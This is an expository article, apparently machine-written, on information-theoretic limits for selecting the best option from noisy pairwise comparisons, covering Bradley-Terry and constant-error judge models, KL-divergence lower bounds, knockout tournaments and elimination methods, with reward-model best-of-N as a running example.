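# Information-theoretic limits on selecting the best option from noisy pairwise comparisons

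## What does it mean to select the best option from noisy comparisons?

Selecting the best option from noisy comparisons means finding the best of several options using only answers to questions of the form "is A better than B?", when some of the answers are wrong. The problem arises where people find it easier to compare two things than to score each one, as in taste tests, chess rankings, online advertising and, more recently, language model training, where annotators read two responses and mark the one they prefer. Much of the computer science work on this problem uses the name "dueling bandits". *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) surveys that work. The name comes from an older problem about slot machines, in which the player sees a numerical payoff and not just the winner of a duel.

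An information-theoretic limit on selection applies to every procedure because it depends on how much information the comparison results contain about the options, not on how a procedure uses that information.

Suppose a selector, which can be a person or a program, wants the best of sixteen draft answers to the same question. Each draft is an option with a true value R that the selector never sees. The selector can show any two drafts to a judge, who names the better one 70% of the time and the worse one otherwise. Each judgment is one comparison, and M is the number of comparisons. With M = 0, the selector picks at random and finds the best draft one time in sixteen.

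### Models of a fallible judge

This judge follows the constant-error model, in which every comparison names the worse option with the same probability e, regardless of the pair or the earlier answers. In *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) treat such a judge as a communication channel that takes the correct answer as a 0 or a 1 and flips it with probability e. This is called a binary symmetric channel, and the tools of information theory apply to it directly.

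A human judge is unlikely to have a constant error rate, since telling a brilliant draft from a hopeless one should be easier than separating two good ones. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone observed that people give different answers about the same pair on different occasions. He supposed that each specimen produces an impression that fluctuates around a typical level, and that the observer reports whichever impression is higher at that moment. In Case V, the simplest version of his law, all the impressions have the same standard deviation, and the distance between two specimens follows from how often each is preferred. If an observer prefers one handwriting sample to another 70% of the time, the two are about 0.74 standard deviations apart.

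Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a very similar model in 1952. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traces his own interest to sensory testing, where tasters tire quickly and do better with two samples at a time. The model gives each option a positive "worth" w and sets the probability of choosing A over B at w(A) / (w(A) + w(B)). (The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same formula for chess in 1929.) Writing the worth as exp(R/β) turns it into the form now in common use:

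P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))/β))

The noise scale β determines how large a difference in value the judge can reliably notice. The judge errs about 5% of the time when two options differ by 3β, 30% of the time when they differ by 0.85β (as in the running example), and 47.5% of the time, close to chance, when they differ by 0.1β. Thurstone's Case V uses a normal curve, while the Bradley-Terry model uses a logistic one, and Bradley reports that the two give very similar results in applications.

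The Bradley-Terry model is appealing partly because it needs few parameters. Sixteen drafts form 120 pairs, each of which could in principle have its own error rate, but the model uses only fifteen differences in value. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) defines an explicit measure of simplicity, which the model maximises under plausible constraints. This simplicity is a reason to try the model first, but not much of a reason to think that judges follow it. Bradley writes that the model usually fits data from food technology and consumer testing. His report is useful, but he is one of the model's inventors and the data cover a fairly narrow range of products.

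"True value" in these models also means value to whoever is answering. In an example from the 1952 paper, two judges compared roast pork from hogs on three diets, and each judge compared each pair five times. One judge chose the pork from the first diet in one of its ten comparisons, and the other chose it in seven.

The choice of model matters most for comparisons among the best drafts. Suppose the values of the sixteen drafts are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and β equals σ. The best draft is then on average 0.48σ above the runner-up, and at that distance the Bradley-Terry judge errs 38% of the time. Against a draft of average value, the best draft leads by about 1.77σ, and the error rate falls to 15%. The constant-error model with e = 0.3 therefore overstates the error rate for easy pairs and understates it for the top two drafts. Both models assume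 that answers are independent given the values, so repeating a comparison always helps. It would not help if the judge made the same mistake every time.

### Three goals

The strictest aim is to return the single best option, with a probability of at most δ of returning any other. At δ = 0.05, the selector must return the top draft with probability at least 0.95, and returning the runner-up counts as a failure just as much as returning the worst draft. This aim presupposes that a best option exists. Busa-Fekete and colleagues point out that "best" is less obvious with pairwise preferences than with numerical payoffs, because preferences can be cyclic. *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (2026) takes a common approach and looks for a Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others with probability above one half. Under both models above,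 the option with the highest value is the Condorcet winner as long as nothing ties with it.

If two options tie for the top, no finite number of comparisons can separate them, and if they nearly tie, the number needed becomes very large. The natural relaxation is to accept any option close enough to the best. Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons*, look for an ε-maximum, which is an option that would win against the true best with probability at least 1/2 − ε. The tolerance ε is a gap in winning probability, not in value. With ε = 0.05, the selector may return any draft that the judge would prefer to the best one at least 45% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this includes every draft whose value is within 0.20β of the best.

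Under the constant-error model, the relaxation is no use. With e = 0.3, every inferior draft beats the best one 30% of the time, so a tolerance below 0.2 admits only the best draft and a tolerance of 0.2 or more admits all sixteen.

Someone who will use the chosen draft may care only how good it is, not whether it is the best. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measure this by the gain, which is the expected true value of the selected option minus the expected value of an option chosen without any preference information. They assume the values are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. Some assumption about the spread of values is necessary here because a constant-error judge's answers depend only on the order of the drafts, not on the distances between them.

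A selector that returns the best option more often can still have a lower expected gain. Among sixteen drafts with quality drawn independently from a normal distribution, the best lies on average 1.77σ above the mean, the runner-up 1.28σ above it, and the worst 1.77σ below. A selector that returns the best draft half the time and the runner-up the other half has an expected gain of 1.53σ over the mean. One that returns the best draft 90% of the time and the worst otherwise has an expected gain of 1.41σ, although it misses the best draft a fifth as often. A bound on failure probability therefore does not translate directly into a bound on expected gain, and Aouad and colleagues note that the earlier work they cite on selection from noisy comparisons does not quantify that gain.

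(The bandit literature has a further aim, low cumulative regret, which charges the selector for every weak option it puts into a comparison along the way. That makes sense when each comparison is also something a customer has to sit through. The three goals above count all comparisons as equally costly.)

### Fixed and adaptive choice of pairs

A selector can choose all its pairs before getting any answers, or choose each pair based on the answers so far. Falahatgar and colleagues call these non-adaptive and adaptive selection. A non-adaptive selector could compare each of the sixteen drafts once with every other, for 120 comparisons, and return the draft with the most wins.

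A knockout tournament is adaptive, because only the winners of one round meet in the next. With a single comparison in each of the fifteen matches, the best draft wins all four of its rounds with probability 0.7⁴, or 24%. Comparing each pair seven times and taking the majority raises the best draft's chance of winning each match to 87% and the tournament to 58%, but requires 105 comparisons. Adaptivity helps because the selector can stop comparing drafts once they are eliminated.

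The number of comparisons needed depends on the number of rounds, where a round is a batch of comparisons that the selector sends off together. *Sorted Top-k in Rounds* (2019) gives a single-round procedure that finds the best of n options with probability at least 8/9, using a number of comparisons that grows like n². According to *Instance-Optimality in the Noisy Value-and Comparison-Model* (2018), this growth drops to linear in n with log*(n) plus a constant number of rounds, where log*(n) is the number of times one must take the logarithm, starting from n, to reach 1. In base 2, log*(n) is three for 16 options and four for 65,536, so a few rounds give nearly all the benefit of choosing comparisons adaptively.

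A lower bound on the number of comparisons that adaptive selectors need also applies to selectors that fix their comparisons in advance, because a fixed plan is an adaptive plan that ignores the answers. A lower bound for fixed plans does not necessarily apply to adaptive ones. This distinction matters for language models because Aouad and colleagues assume a fixed dataset whose pairs do not depend on the values of the options.

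### What one comparison is worth

If a selector has no idea which of two drafts, A and B, is better, and the judge with e = 0.3 picks A, the odds that A is better rise from 1:1 to 7:3. There are two useful ways to measure the value of this change.

Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing one random quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Entropy is the usual measure of uncertainty, and for an event of probability e it is H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1−e) log₂(1−e), in bits. When A and B are equally likely to be better, the uncertainty before the answer is one bit. After the answer, the probabilities are 70% and 30%, with an entropy of 0.881 bits, so the comparison has provided 0.119 bits of information. If the selector had already been 90% sure that A was better, the same comparison would have provided only 0.044 bits on average. Mutual information is highest when the starting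 odds are even, and this maximum is the capacity of the channel, 1 − H(e), where e is the probability of a wrong answer.

KL divergence (Kullback-Leibler divergence, in full) measures how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln(P(y)/Q(y))

The sum runs over the possible outcomes y, and the natural logarithm makes the unit the nat, about 1.44 bits. For the comparison of A with B, let P be the distribution of the judge's answer when A is better (70% "A", 30% "B") and Q the distribution when B is better (30% "A", 70% "B"). An answer of "A" is 7/3 times as probable under P as under Q, which counts as ln(7/3) = 0.847 nats of evidence for A, and an answer of "B" counts as the same amount against. If A really is better, the average is 0.7 × 0.847 − 0.3 × 0.847 = 0.339 nats. For a general error rate the same calculation gives

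D(e) = (1−2e) ln((1−e)/e)

Evidence from independent answers adds up, so ten comparisons of the same two drafts yield 3.39 nats on average, which corresponds to odds of about 30 to 1.

The last column of the table converts this into a number of questions. Zhu and colleagues describe a routine that repeats one yes-or-no question until the probability of one answer reaches 1 − δ, and they give a formula for an upper bound on the average number of repetitions. The figures in the column apply that formula to a single pair of drafts at δ = 0.01.

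| Error rate e | Capacity 1 − H(e), bits | D(e), nats | Questions to settle one pair at 99% (average, at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.531 | 1.758 | 3.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.119 | 0.339 | 15 |
| 0.45 | 0.007 | 0.020 | 230 |

Capacity is the KL divergence between the judge's answers and a fair coin, whereas D(e) is the KL divergence between the judge's answers when A is better and its answers when B is better. If e = 1/2 − g for a small g, capacity is about 2g² nats and D(e) is about 8g² nats, so halving the judge's edge over chance cuts both to about a quarter.

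Capacity and D(e) behave differently when the judge is very accurate. Capacity levels off because a yes-or-no answer cannot carry more than one bit, while D(e) grows without limit as e approaches zero. At e = 0.001, capacity is 0.989 bits and D(e) is 6.89 nats. *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* (2023) uses both quantities in its lower bound on the number of comparisons needed to name the best option. The bound has one term that depends on capacity but not on δ, and another that depends on D(e) and grows as δ shrinks. Both terms are proportional to the number of options.

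### Base policy, proxy and best-of-N

The base policy is the distribution an option is drawn from when there is no preference information. For the sixteen drafts it could be uniform, and for a language model it is the model's ordinary sampling of responses to a prompt. KL divergence also measures how far a selector departs from this default. A selector whose choice is fully determined by the comparisons puts probability 1 on a draft that had probability 1/16 under the uniform draw, so its divergence is ln 16 ≈ 2.77 nats. A divergence budget K is an upper limit on this divergence.

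With language models, the selector rarely has comparisons of the responses it must choose between. Developers instead collect comparisons of other responses beforehand and use them to fit a proxy, a score that stands in for the true value. The proxy is usually a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number. Developers train it so that the Bradley-Terry probabilities computed from its scores match the annotators' choices. The simplest way to use a proxy is best-of-N, which draws N candidates from the base policy, scores each with the proxy and returns the one with the highest score. With N = 16 and a language model writing the drafts, this is the running example with a learned score in place of the judge. Unlike the judge, a reward model ordinarily gives the same draft the same score every time, so scoring a draft repeatedly does not average out the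 errors.

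## How many comparisons are needed when every answer has the same error rate?

Naming one of n options takes log₂ n bits, and one comparison supplies at most 1 − H(e) bits, the judge's capacity. Dividing the first by the second gives a quick estimate of the number of comparisons needed. With n = 1,000 and e = 0.3, the estimate is 9.97 / 0.119, or about 84 comparisons.

This estimate is far too low. Eighty-four comparisons involve at most 168 different options, so the judge never sees at least 832 of the thousand. If each option is equally likely to be the best, there is at least an 83% chance that the judge never sees the best one, and then the selector can only guess.

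The number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to n, the number of options, because the selector has to rule out every option except one. Even if the judge never errs, each comparison eliminates at most one option, so finding the best of 1,000 takes 999 comparisons, although the answer is only about ten bits long.

### Why counting bits fails

Dividing by capacity gives a valid lower bound. With a 5% failure probability, the exact version of the argument, Fano's inequality, gives 77 comparisons. But a selector could get close to that bound only if every comparison provided as much information about which option is best as the capacity allows, and most comparisons provide almost none.

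Suppose all orderings of the options are equally likely, and the selector first compares A with B. The answer gives 0.119 bits about which of the two is better. It helps identify the best option overall only if that option is A or B, which has probability 2/n. The first comparison therefore gives (2/n)(1 − H(e)) bits about the best option. For n = 1,000, this is 0.00024 bits, a five-hundredth of the capacity. Comparisons between options that have already won several times give more, but the selector needs many comparisons to find those options.

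Counting bits nearly works for searching a sorted list. Suppose 1,000 drafts already stand in the correct order, and the selector wants to find the place of a new one. Comparing the new draft with the middle one splits the possible places in half, so the answer carries the full capacity. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, determined the average number of comparisons for this task, up to terms that become negligible as n grows:

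(1 − δ) log₂ n / (1 − H(e)) + 2 ln(1/δ) / D(e)

For the same error rate and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 97 comparisons. The first term accounts for 80 of them, and the second term covers the extra comparisons needed to be sure about the neighbour on each side.

The length of an answer is a poor guide to how many noisy readings it takes to find it. *Computing with Noisy Information* (Feige, Raghavan and colleagues, 1994), which formally introduced this model, also studied functions of n bits. The bits can be pictured as a row of switches that the selector reads with error probability e. Finding out whether any switch is on takes on the order of n log(1/δ) readings, and finding out whether an even number are on takes on the order of n log(n/δ). Both answers are a single yes or no, so counting bits would give an estimate of only about eight readings at e = 0.3, whatever the value of n.

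### The lower bound and its proof

Zhu and colleagues considered selectors that fail with probability at most δ however the options are ordered. They proved that, for the ordering on which such a selector uses the most comparisons, the average number M satisfies

M ≥ (n − 1) ln(1/(4δ)) / D(e)

At e = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, each of the n − 1 inferior options adds 4.75 comparisons. The total is about 4,744 for 1,000 options and about 71 for the sixteen drafts.

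(The theorem as printed has n where the proof gives n − 1, which would raise the two figures to 4,749 and 76. The proof is right. With n = 2, e = 0.3 and δ = 0.001, the printed version would require 33 comparisons on average, whereas repeating the question until one draft is far enough ahead takes at most 22.5.)

The proof compares two cases that are hard to tell apart. In the first, the sixteen drafts are numbered from worst to best, so draft 16 is the best. In the second, one of the lower drafts, say draft 5, is the best instead, and the other fifteen keep their order. The selector does not know how the numbers relate to quality. A good selector must return draft 16 in the first case and draft 5 in the second, using only the judge's answers.

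Most answers don't help tell the two worlds apart, because their odds are the same in both. This is true of any comparison that leaves out draft 5, and of any comparison between draft 5 and one of drafts 1 to 4, which are worse in both worlds. The odds differ only when draft 5 is compared with one of drafts 6 to 16. The judge then prefers draft 5 with probability 30% in the first world and 70% in the second. These are the informative comparisons for draft 5.

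The argument then needs three standard results.

The first is Le Cam's two-point method, which uses total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between any event's probabilities in the two worlds. A selector that meets its target returns draft 16 with probability at least 1 − δ in the first world and at most δ in the second. The TV between the worlds must therefore be at least 1 − 2δ, which is equivalent to δ ≥ (1 − TV)/2. If the answers look too similar in the two worlds, the selector misses its target in at least one of them.

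The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality states that this distance, TV, is at most 1 − ½ exp(−KL), where KL is the KL divergence between the full records of questions and answers in the two worlds. Substituting this into Le Cam's result gives δ ≥ ¼ exp(−KL), so KL must be at least ln(1/(4δ)) nats, which is 1.61 nats for δ = 0.05.

The divergence decomposition then gives the total divergence between the two worlds as D(e) times the expected number of informative comparisons for draft 5, with the expectation taken in the first world. The answer to each informative comparison adds D(e) on average. An adaptive selector chooses its questions based on earlier answers, but those choices add no divergence because it uses the same rule in both worlds.

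What remains is to decide which draft to promote. A comparison touches two drafts, so one might expect it to count twice, once for each of them. It counts only once, because it is informative only for the worse of the two. Take a comparison of drafts 5 and 9. Promoting draft 5 to the top would reverse their order, but promoting draft 9 would leave it above draft 5, where it already was. The M comparisons are therefore divided among the fifteen inferior drafts without overlap, and at least one draft gets no more than M/15 informative comparisons on average. Promoting that draft gives

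δ ≥ ¼ exp(−M D(e)/(n − 1))

and solving for M gives the bound.

Suppose a selector uses only 40 comparisons. Then some draft is the worse one of the pair in at most 2.67 of them on average, and the comparisons provide at most 0.90 nats of evidence about whether that draft is actually the best. The selector must therefore fail at least 10% of the time in one of the two worlds, which is twice the permitted rate.

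The bound is stated for the ordering that requires the most comparisons, but it also holds on average over random orderings. This is because a selector can shuffle the labels of the drafts before it starts, which makes its average number of comparisons and its failure probability the same for every ordering. The bound assumes that the selector knows e, but it should also apply to a selector that does not, since having less information is unlikely to help.

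Feige and colleagues had already shown that the number of comparisons needed grows like n log(1/δ), but their lower bound divides by ln((1−e)/e), while the newer one divides by D(e). Their proof uses the largest possible effect of each answer on the odds, while the divergence decomposition uses the average effect. The two divisors differ by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e), which is 2.5 here and 10 for a judge with e = 0.45.

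The same method shows how many more comparisons a selector needs if it fixes all its pairs in advance. Sixteen drafts form 120 pairs, so a plan with M comparisons must include some pair that it compares at most M/120 times on average. *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* makes that pair the best draft and the runner-up, then swaps them. Both drafts beat all the rest, so the swap leaves the odds of every other comparison unchanged. For n options, the selector therefore needs at least n(n−1)/2 × ln(1/(4δ))/D(e) comparisons, which is 570 for sixteen drafts and about 2.4 million for 1,000 options.

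### Knockout tournaments

Feige and colleagues begin with the obvious approach, which is to take a method that works with a perfect judge and repeat every comparison until the result is reliable. Without noise, finding the best of n options takes n − 1 comparisons. If the repeated result of each comparison is wrong with probability at most δ/n, the probability that any of them is wrong is below δ. Reaching that reliability takes on the order of log(n/δ) repetitions per comparison, so the total is on the order of n log(n/δ).

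Some methods need a very low error rate in each comparison. Suppose a method keeps a current champion and compares it with each remaining option in turn. If the best of 1,000 options comes first, it has to win 999 comparisons in a row to be selected, and a 1% chance of losing each one would almost certainly eliminate it.

In a knockout tournament, the best of 1,000 options plays at most ten matches. Mistakes in the other 989 or so matches do no harm, because it doesn't matter which inferior option advances. If every match repeats its comparison the same number of times, the repetition therefore only has to reduce the error per match to about δ/log₂ n, and the total number of comparisons falls to the order of n log log n.

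Feige and colleagues remove the remaining factor by repeating comparisons more often in later rounds, which have fewer matches. In their schedule, which they compare to the NBA basketball championship, teams play one game in the first round, three in the second, five in the third, and so on. Half of the matches are in the first round and a quarter are in the second, so few matches require a long series. With n teams, the total stays below 3n games.

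For the sixteen drafts, this schedule takes 37 comparisons (8 × 1 + 4 × 3 + 2 × 5 + 1 × 7), and the best draft wins 40% of the time at e = 0.3. It would win 24% of the time with one comparison per match and 58% with seven. With 1,024 drafts, the best wins 28% of the time under this schedule, compared with 3% under single comparisons. The probability of failure stays below a fixed limit as the number of drafts grows, and multiplying the number of comparisons in every round by a constant times log(1/δ) reduces that probability to δ.

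The reason the total is only of order n is easier to see if the selector sets an error allowance for each round. Let the best option lose in the first round with probability at most δ/2, in the second with probability at most δ/4, and so on. These allowances add up to less than δ. Settling a match with error probability q takes roughly ln(1/q)/D(e) comparisons, so halving the allowance adds ln 2/D(e) comparisons to each match, which is about two at e = 0.3. Meanwhile, the number of matches halves. Adding up the rounds, the total comes to about

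n (ln(1/δ) + 2 ln 2) / D(e)

plus a rounding term, also proportional to n, because each match uses a whole number of comparisons. The factor of log n has gone.

The next table gives figures for these methods at e = 0.3 and δ = 0.05. Each match continues until one option leads by a fixed number of answers, which is equivalent to the stopping rule for a single pair when e is constant. A lead of k means odds of (7/3)^k to 1 in favour of the leader. Gu and Xu prove that reaching this lead takes at most k/(1 − 2e) comparisons on average, or 2.5k here. The figures for the three methods use the smallest whole-number leads that keep the probability of failure below 5%, except that the rising leads follow one of many workable schedules.

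| Method | 16 drafts | 1,000 options |
|---|---|---|
| Champion meets each option in turn | 261 | 29,970 |
| Knockout, same lead in every round | 222 | 17,390 |
| Knockout, rising leads | 181 | 13,330 |
| Lower bound | 71 | 4,744 |

With sixteen drafts, the rising leads are 4, 5, 7 and 9. They save less than it appears from the table, because a constant lead of 5 would take 182 comparisons and just miss the 5% target, at 5.6%. There is little to gain from distributing comparisons well across only four rounds. With 1,000 options, the leads are 4, 6, 7, 8 and so on up to 14, and they save nearly a quarter of the comparisons that a constant lead would need.

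If each team plays only once a day, the NBA schedule takes 1 + 3 + … + 19 = 100 days for a field of 1,024. Feige and colleagues give a second tournament that takes only on the order of log(n/δ) days, with the same order of magnitude of games. It places the teams on the nodes of a tree. Neighbouring groups of three play short tournaments, and the winner of each group moves up a level. The best team sometimes moves down, but on average it moves up. A team that reaches the top stays there until it has lost more games there than it has won.

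### Matching the lower bound as δ shrinks

The 1994 tournament bounds and the lower bound grow at the same rate in n but differ by a constant factor. Zhu and colleagues close this gap for small δ with an algorithm that makes nearly all its comparisons in a single pass through the options.

The selector first puts each option into a sample with probability 1/ln n and runs a knockout tournament to find the best option in the sample. With 1,000 options, the sample contains about 145. The selector then compares each of the other options with that winner, repeating the comparison until it can identify the better one with confidence 1 − δ, and discards every option that seems worse. Finally, it runs a second tournament among the remaining options and the sample's winner.

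The two tournaments need few comparisons because few options take part in them. On average, only about six of the remaining 855 options are truly better than the best of the 145 chosen at random. The filter also lets through some inferior options by mistake, at most a fraction δ of them, or about 43 at δ = 0.05. As n grows and δ shrinks, the tournaments' share of the comparisons becomes negligible, and nearly all are made in the filter, which needs about ln(1/δ)/D(e) for each option.

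The best option can be lost in three ways. The first tournament may return the wrong winner, the filter may discard the best option, or the second tournament may eliminate it. Each happens with probability at most δ, so the selector fails with probability at most 3δ. Running every step with δ/3 restores the original target, and for small δ this barely changes the logarithm. The average number of comparisons is therefore

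(1 + o(1)) n ln(1/δ) / D(e)

where o(1) stands for a term that goes to zero as n grows and δ shrinks. The lower bound has the same leading term, so no better method can improve on it by more than a vanishing fraction.

The knockout with halving allowances also reaches this constant, because its other terms do not depend on δ and so become negligible next to n ln(1/δ)/D(e) as δ goes to zero. The filter has the practical advantage that all its matches involve the same reference option, so the selector can run them side by side.

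The two bounds still differ considerably at the failure probabilities people would ordinarily choose. The lower bound contains ln(1/(4δ)) and the upper bound contains ln(1/δ). The ratio of the first logarithm to the second is 0.54 at δ = 0.05, 0.80 at δ = 0.001 and 0.90 at one in a million. At δ = 0.25, the lower bound falls to zero, although a selector still has to make some comparisons. For the sixteen drafts at δ = 0.05, the best possible average therefore lies between 71 and 181 comparisons.

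Whether the two bounds match also depends on how accurate the judge is. They still match as e approaches one half, where both grow without limit. If the judge is so accurate that a single answer meets the target, about n comparisons are enough, and a formula that permits a fraction of a comparison per option no longer applies. Between these cases, Zhu and colleagues know the required number of comparisons only up to a constant factor, because the number of repetitions has to be a whole number.

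All these upper bounds count the average number of comparisons for a selector that can stop a match early when the answers agree. A selector with a fixed total needs enough comparisons to allow for unlucky runs of wrong answers. For a fixed total, *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* gives upper and lower bounds that agree up to a constant factor, except when e and δ both go to zero, a case it leaves open. The difference between the two settings can be large with a very accurate judge, because the known method for a fixed total uses a number of comparisons proportional to one over the capacity, and the capacity is only about a tenth of D(e) at e = 0.001.

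### Why a full ranking costs more

Finding the best option takes fewer comparisons than finding one in the middle of the ranking. Feige and colleagues show that selecting the k-th best of n options takes on the order of n log(k/δ) comparisons for k up to n/2. The number of comparisons per option does not depend on n when k = 1, but for the median it grows like log(n/δ), as it does for a complete ranking.

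The exact constant for finding the k-th best option is still unknown. Gu, Li and Xu (2025) list it as an open problem in *Tight Bounds for Noisy Computation of High-Influence Functions, Connectivity, and Threshold*, but they settle the corresponding question about switches. They show that deciding whether at least k of n switches are on takes n ln(k/δ)/D(e) readings, up to a vanishing fraction, for every k up to (n+1)/2 and small δ. When k = 1, the task is to decide whether any switch is on, and the formula matches the one for finding the best option. The same formula is therefore a natural guess for the k-th best, but comparing two options is different from reading one switch, and the proof does not carry over directly.

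For a complete ranking, Gu and Xu found the constant. With a failure probability that goes to zero as n grows, the selector needs

(1/(1 − H(e)) + ln 2/D(e)) n log₂ n

comparisons, again up to a vanishing fraction. For 1,000 options at e = 0.3, this leading term is about 104,000, roughly eight times what the knockout with rising leads uses to find only the best.

The first part of the constant comes from counting bits, which is a much better guide here than it was for finding the best option. Identifying one of the n! possible rankings takes about n log₂ n bits, and a comparison can supply close to its full capacity about the ranking. The second part comes from the need to be confident that the whole ranking is correct. Even checking a finished ranking would mean comparing each of the n − 1 pairs of neighbours. One wrong pair makes the ranking wrong, so each check must have an error probability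 of about 1/n or less, which takes on the order of log n repetitions per pair. A knockout tournament avoids this repetition because nearly all of its matches can go wrong without affecting the result.

Gu and Xu show that the same comparisons cannot serve both purposes, so the selector needs the sum of the two totals. They divide the true ranking into groups of about log n neighbours and consider an easier task, in which the selector is told whenever two options belong to the same group and need not rank the options within a group. This task still requires almost all of the n log₂ n bits, which have to come from comparisons between different groups. Checking neighbours mostly takes comparisons within groups, which are separate from these.

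## How does the number grow when options are close in value?

If the judge errs at a constant rate, the number of comparisons needed does not depend on how close the options are in value. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the number needed to tell two options apart grows without limit as their values approach each other.

### The inverse-square law

Suppose A is better than B by a value gap Δ. In the formula for D(e), the weight of one answer, ln((1−e)/e), is then Δ/β, and the majority of right answers over wrong ones, 1 − 2e, is tanh(Δ/(2β)). The average evidence from one comparison is therefore

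D = (Δ/β) tanh(Δ/(2β)) ≈ Δ²/(2β²)

The approximation holds for small Δ. The gap is squared because, as it shrinks, each answer becomes weaker evidence and correct answers outnumber wrong ones by less.

The judge errs 27% of the time on a pair with Δ = β and 47.5% of the time on a pair with Δ = 0.1β, and D falls from 0.462 nats to 0.0050 nats. A selector that knows the size of the gap, but not its direction, can stop when one option leads by 3 answers for the first pair and by 30 for the second. Either lead gives odds of about 20 to 1 that the leading option is better, so the failure probability is 4.7%. The selector needs an average of 5.9 comparisons for the first pair and 544 for the second, so a tenfold smaller gap requires 92 times as many.

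Most papers measure the gap as g, the amount by which the better option's chance of winning exceeds one half. For close pairs under the Bradley-Terry model, g is about Δ/(4β), so the law has the same form in either unit. Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don’t Help*, derive it for a selector that repeats one comparison a fixed number of times and takes the majority. A total of ln(1/δ)/(2g²) repetitions is always enough. For the pair with Δ = 0.1β and δ = 0.05, this is about 2,400. It is more than 544 partly because a selector with a fixed total cannot stop early after a lucky lead.

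### Evidence against every alternative

The lower bound for a constant-error judge compared the true world with others in which an inferior draft moved to the top. Once the values can be anything, there are infinitely many such worlds. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, proved an inequality that handles all of them in the same way. Applied to comparisons, it requires, for every alternative world in which a different option is best,

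Σ E[N(A,B)] d(A,B) ≥ D(δ)

The sum runs over all pairs. N(A,B) is the number of times the selector compares A with B, and its expectation is taken in the true world. d(A,B) is the KL divergence between the judge's answers about that pair in the true world and in the alternative. D is the function used above for error rates, now applied to the failure probability.

The left side is the total divergence between the two records of questions and answers, by the same decomposition as in the constant-error proof. To get the right side, we keep only whether the selector returned the option that is best in the true world. Discarding the rest of the record cannot increase the KL divergence. A selector that meets its target returns this option with probability at least 1 − δ in the true world and at most δ in the alternative, and the divergence between those two probabilities is at least D(δ).

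At δ = 0.05, this is 2.65 nats, whereas the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality gave only 1.61. The higher value also raises the minimum average number of comparisons for a constant-error judge, from 71 to 117 for sixteen drafts at e = 0.3.

The selector needs more comparisons if it doesn't know the size of the gap. If it knows that A and B differ by exactly Δ, the only alternative is that B leads by Δ, and d is D(e). If it doesn't know the gap, B might lead by a tiny amount, which would make the judge's answers almost a fair coin toss. In that case d is the divergence from a fair coin, which equals the judge's capacity. For close pairs, this is about Δ²/(8β²) nats, a quarter of D(e). At δ = 0.05, the minimum is then about 24 comparisons for Δ = β and 2,120 for Δ = 0.1β.

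There is a further, much smaller, penalty for very close pairs. Ren, Liu and Shroff (2019), in *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking*, show that a method that has to work for every gap size needs on the order of

(1/g²) (ln(1/δ) + ln ln(1/g))

comparisons for almost all small values of g. Such a method has to keep asking whether it has enough evidence yet, and every check is another opportunity to stop with the wrong answer. The double logarithm grows extremely slowly. It is 1.3 at g = 0.025 and 2.6 when g is one in a million.

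### How often to compare each pair

The inequality gives one constraint for each alternative world, and the selector wants to satisfy them all with as few comparisons as possible. Let w(A,B) be the share of comparisons that go to the pair A and B. The smallest possible average number of comparisons is then at least D(δ)/Γ*, where

Γ* = max over w of min over alternative worlds of Σ w(A,B) d(A,B)

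*Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (2016) gives this kind of bound for ordinary bandits. The expression describes a game in which a planner chooses the shares and an adversary then picks the alternative world that those shares are worst at ruling out. Γ* is the most evidence per comparison that the planner can guarantee, whichever world the adversary picks.

In the running example, suppose the values of the sixteen drafts are at their average positions under a normal distribution and β = σ. If the planner knows which draft is best and includes it in every comparison, the evidence against each rival comes only from that rival's comparisons with the best draft. At δ = 0.05, the runner-up needs about 94 comparisons and the worst draft about 5. The total for all fifteen rivals is 262, and the runner-up accounts for 36% of it. For close rivals, the total is proportional to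 the sum of 1/Δ² over all the rivals, and this sum appears in most of the results below.

Including the best draft in every comparison is slightly wasteful. Suppose there are three drafts, and the best, A, leads both B and C by the same small gap. The obvious plan splits the comparisons equally between A against B and A against C. The optimal plan gives about 42% to each of those pairs and 15% to B against C, and needs about 7% fewer comparisons in total. Under the obvious plan, comparing A with C gives no evidence about whether B beats A, because if A were no better than B, C could be worse by the same amount and the results for A against C would look the same. Including some comparisons of B with C rules this out.

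### Elimination in rounds

The optimal shares depend on the values, which the selector does not know. One practical solution is to start with rough comparisons, drop the options that are clearly worse, and compare the rest more carefully.

Methods of this kind do not need the Bradley-Terry formula and usually rely on two weaker assumptions about any three options with A better than B and B better than C. Under strong stochastic transitivity, A's winning-probability gap over C is at least as large as the larger of A's gap over B and B's gap over C. Under the stochastic triangle inequality, it is no larger than the sum of those two gaps. So if the judge prefers A to B 60% of the time and B to C 65% of the time, the judge must prefer A to C between 65% and 75% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model satisfies both assumptions and gives 73.6% in this case.

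Under these assumptions, Falahatgar and colleagues find an option within ε of the best, in winning probability, using on the order of (n/ε²) ln(1/δ) comparisons. They run a knockout tournament in which each round has its own error allowance, as in the constant-error case, and also its own share of the tolerance ε, which is 0.26ε/2^(i/3) in round i. The best remaining option may lose to one that is nearly as good, but the triangle inequality ensures that these small losses add up to at most ε. If the best survivor of a round is not the option that beat the previous best, it ranks at least as high as that option, so by transitivity it is at least as close to the previous best.

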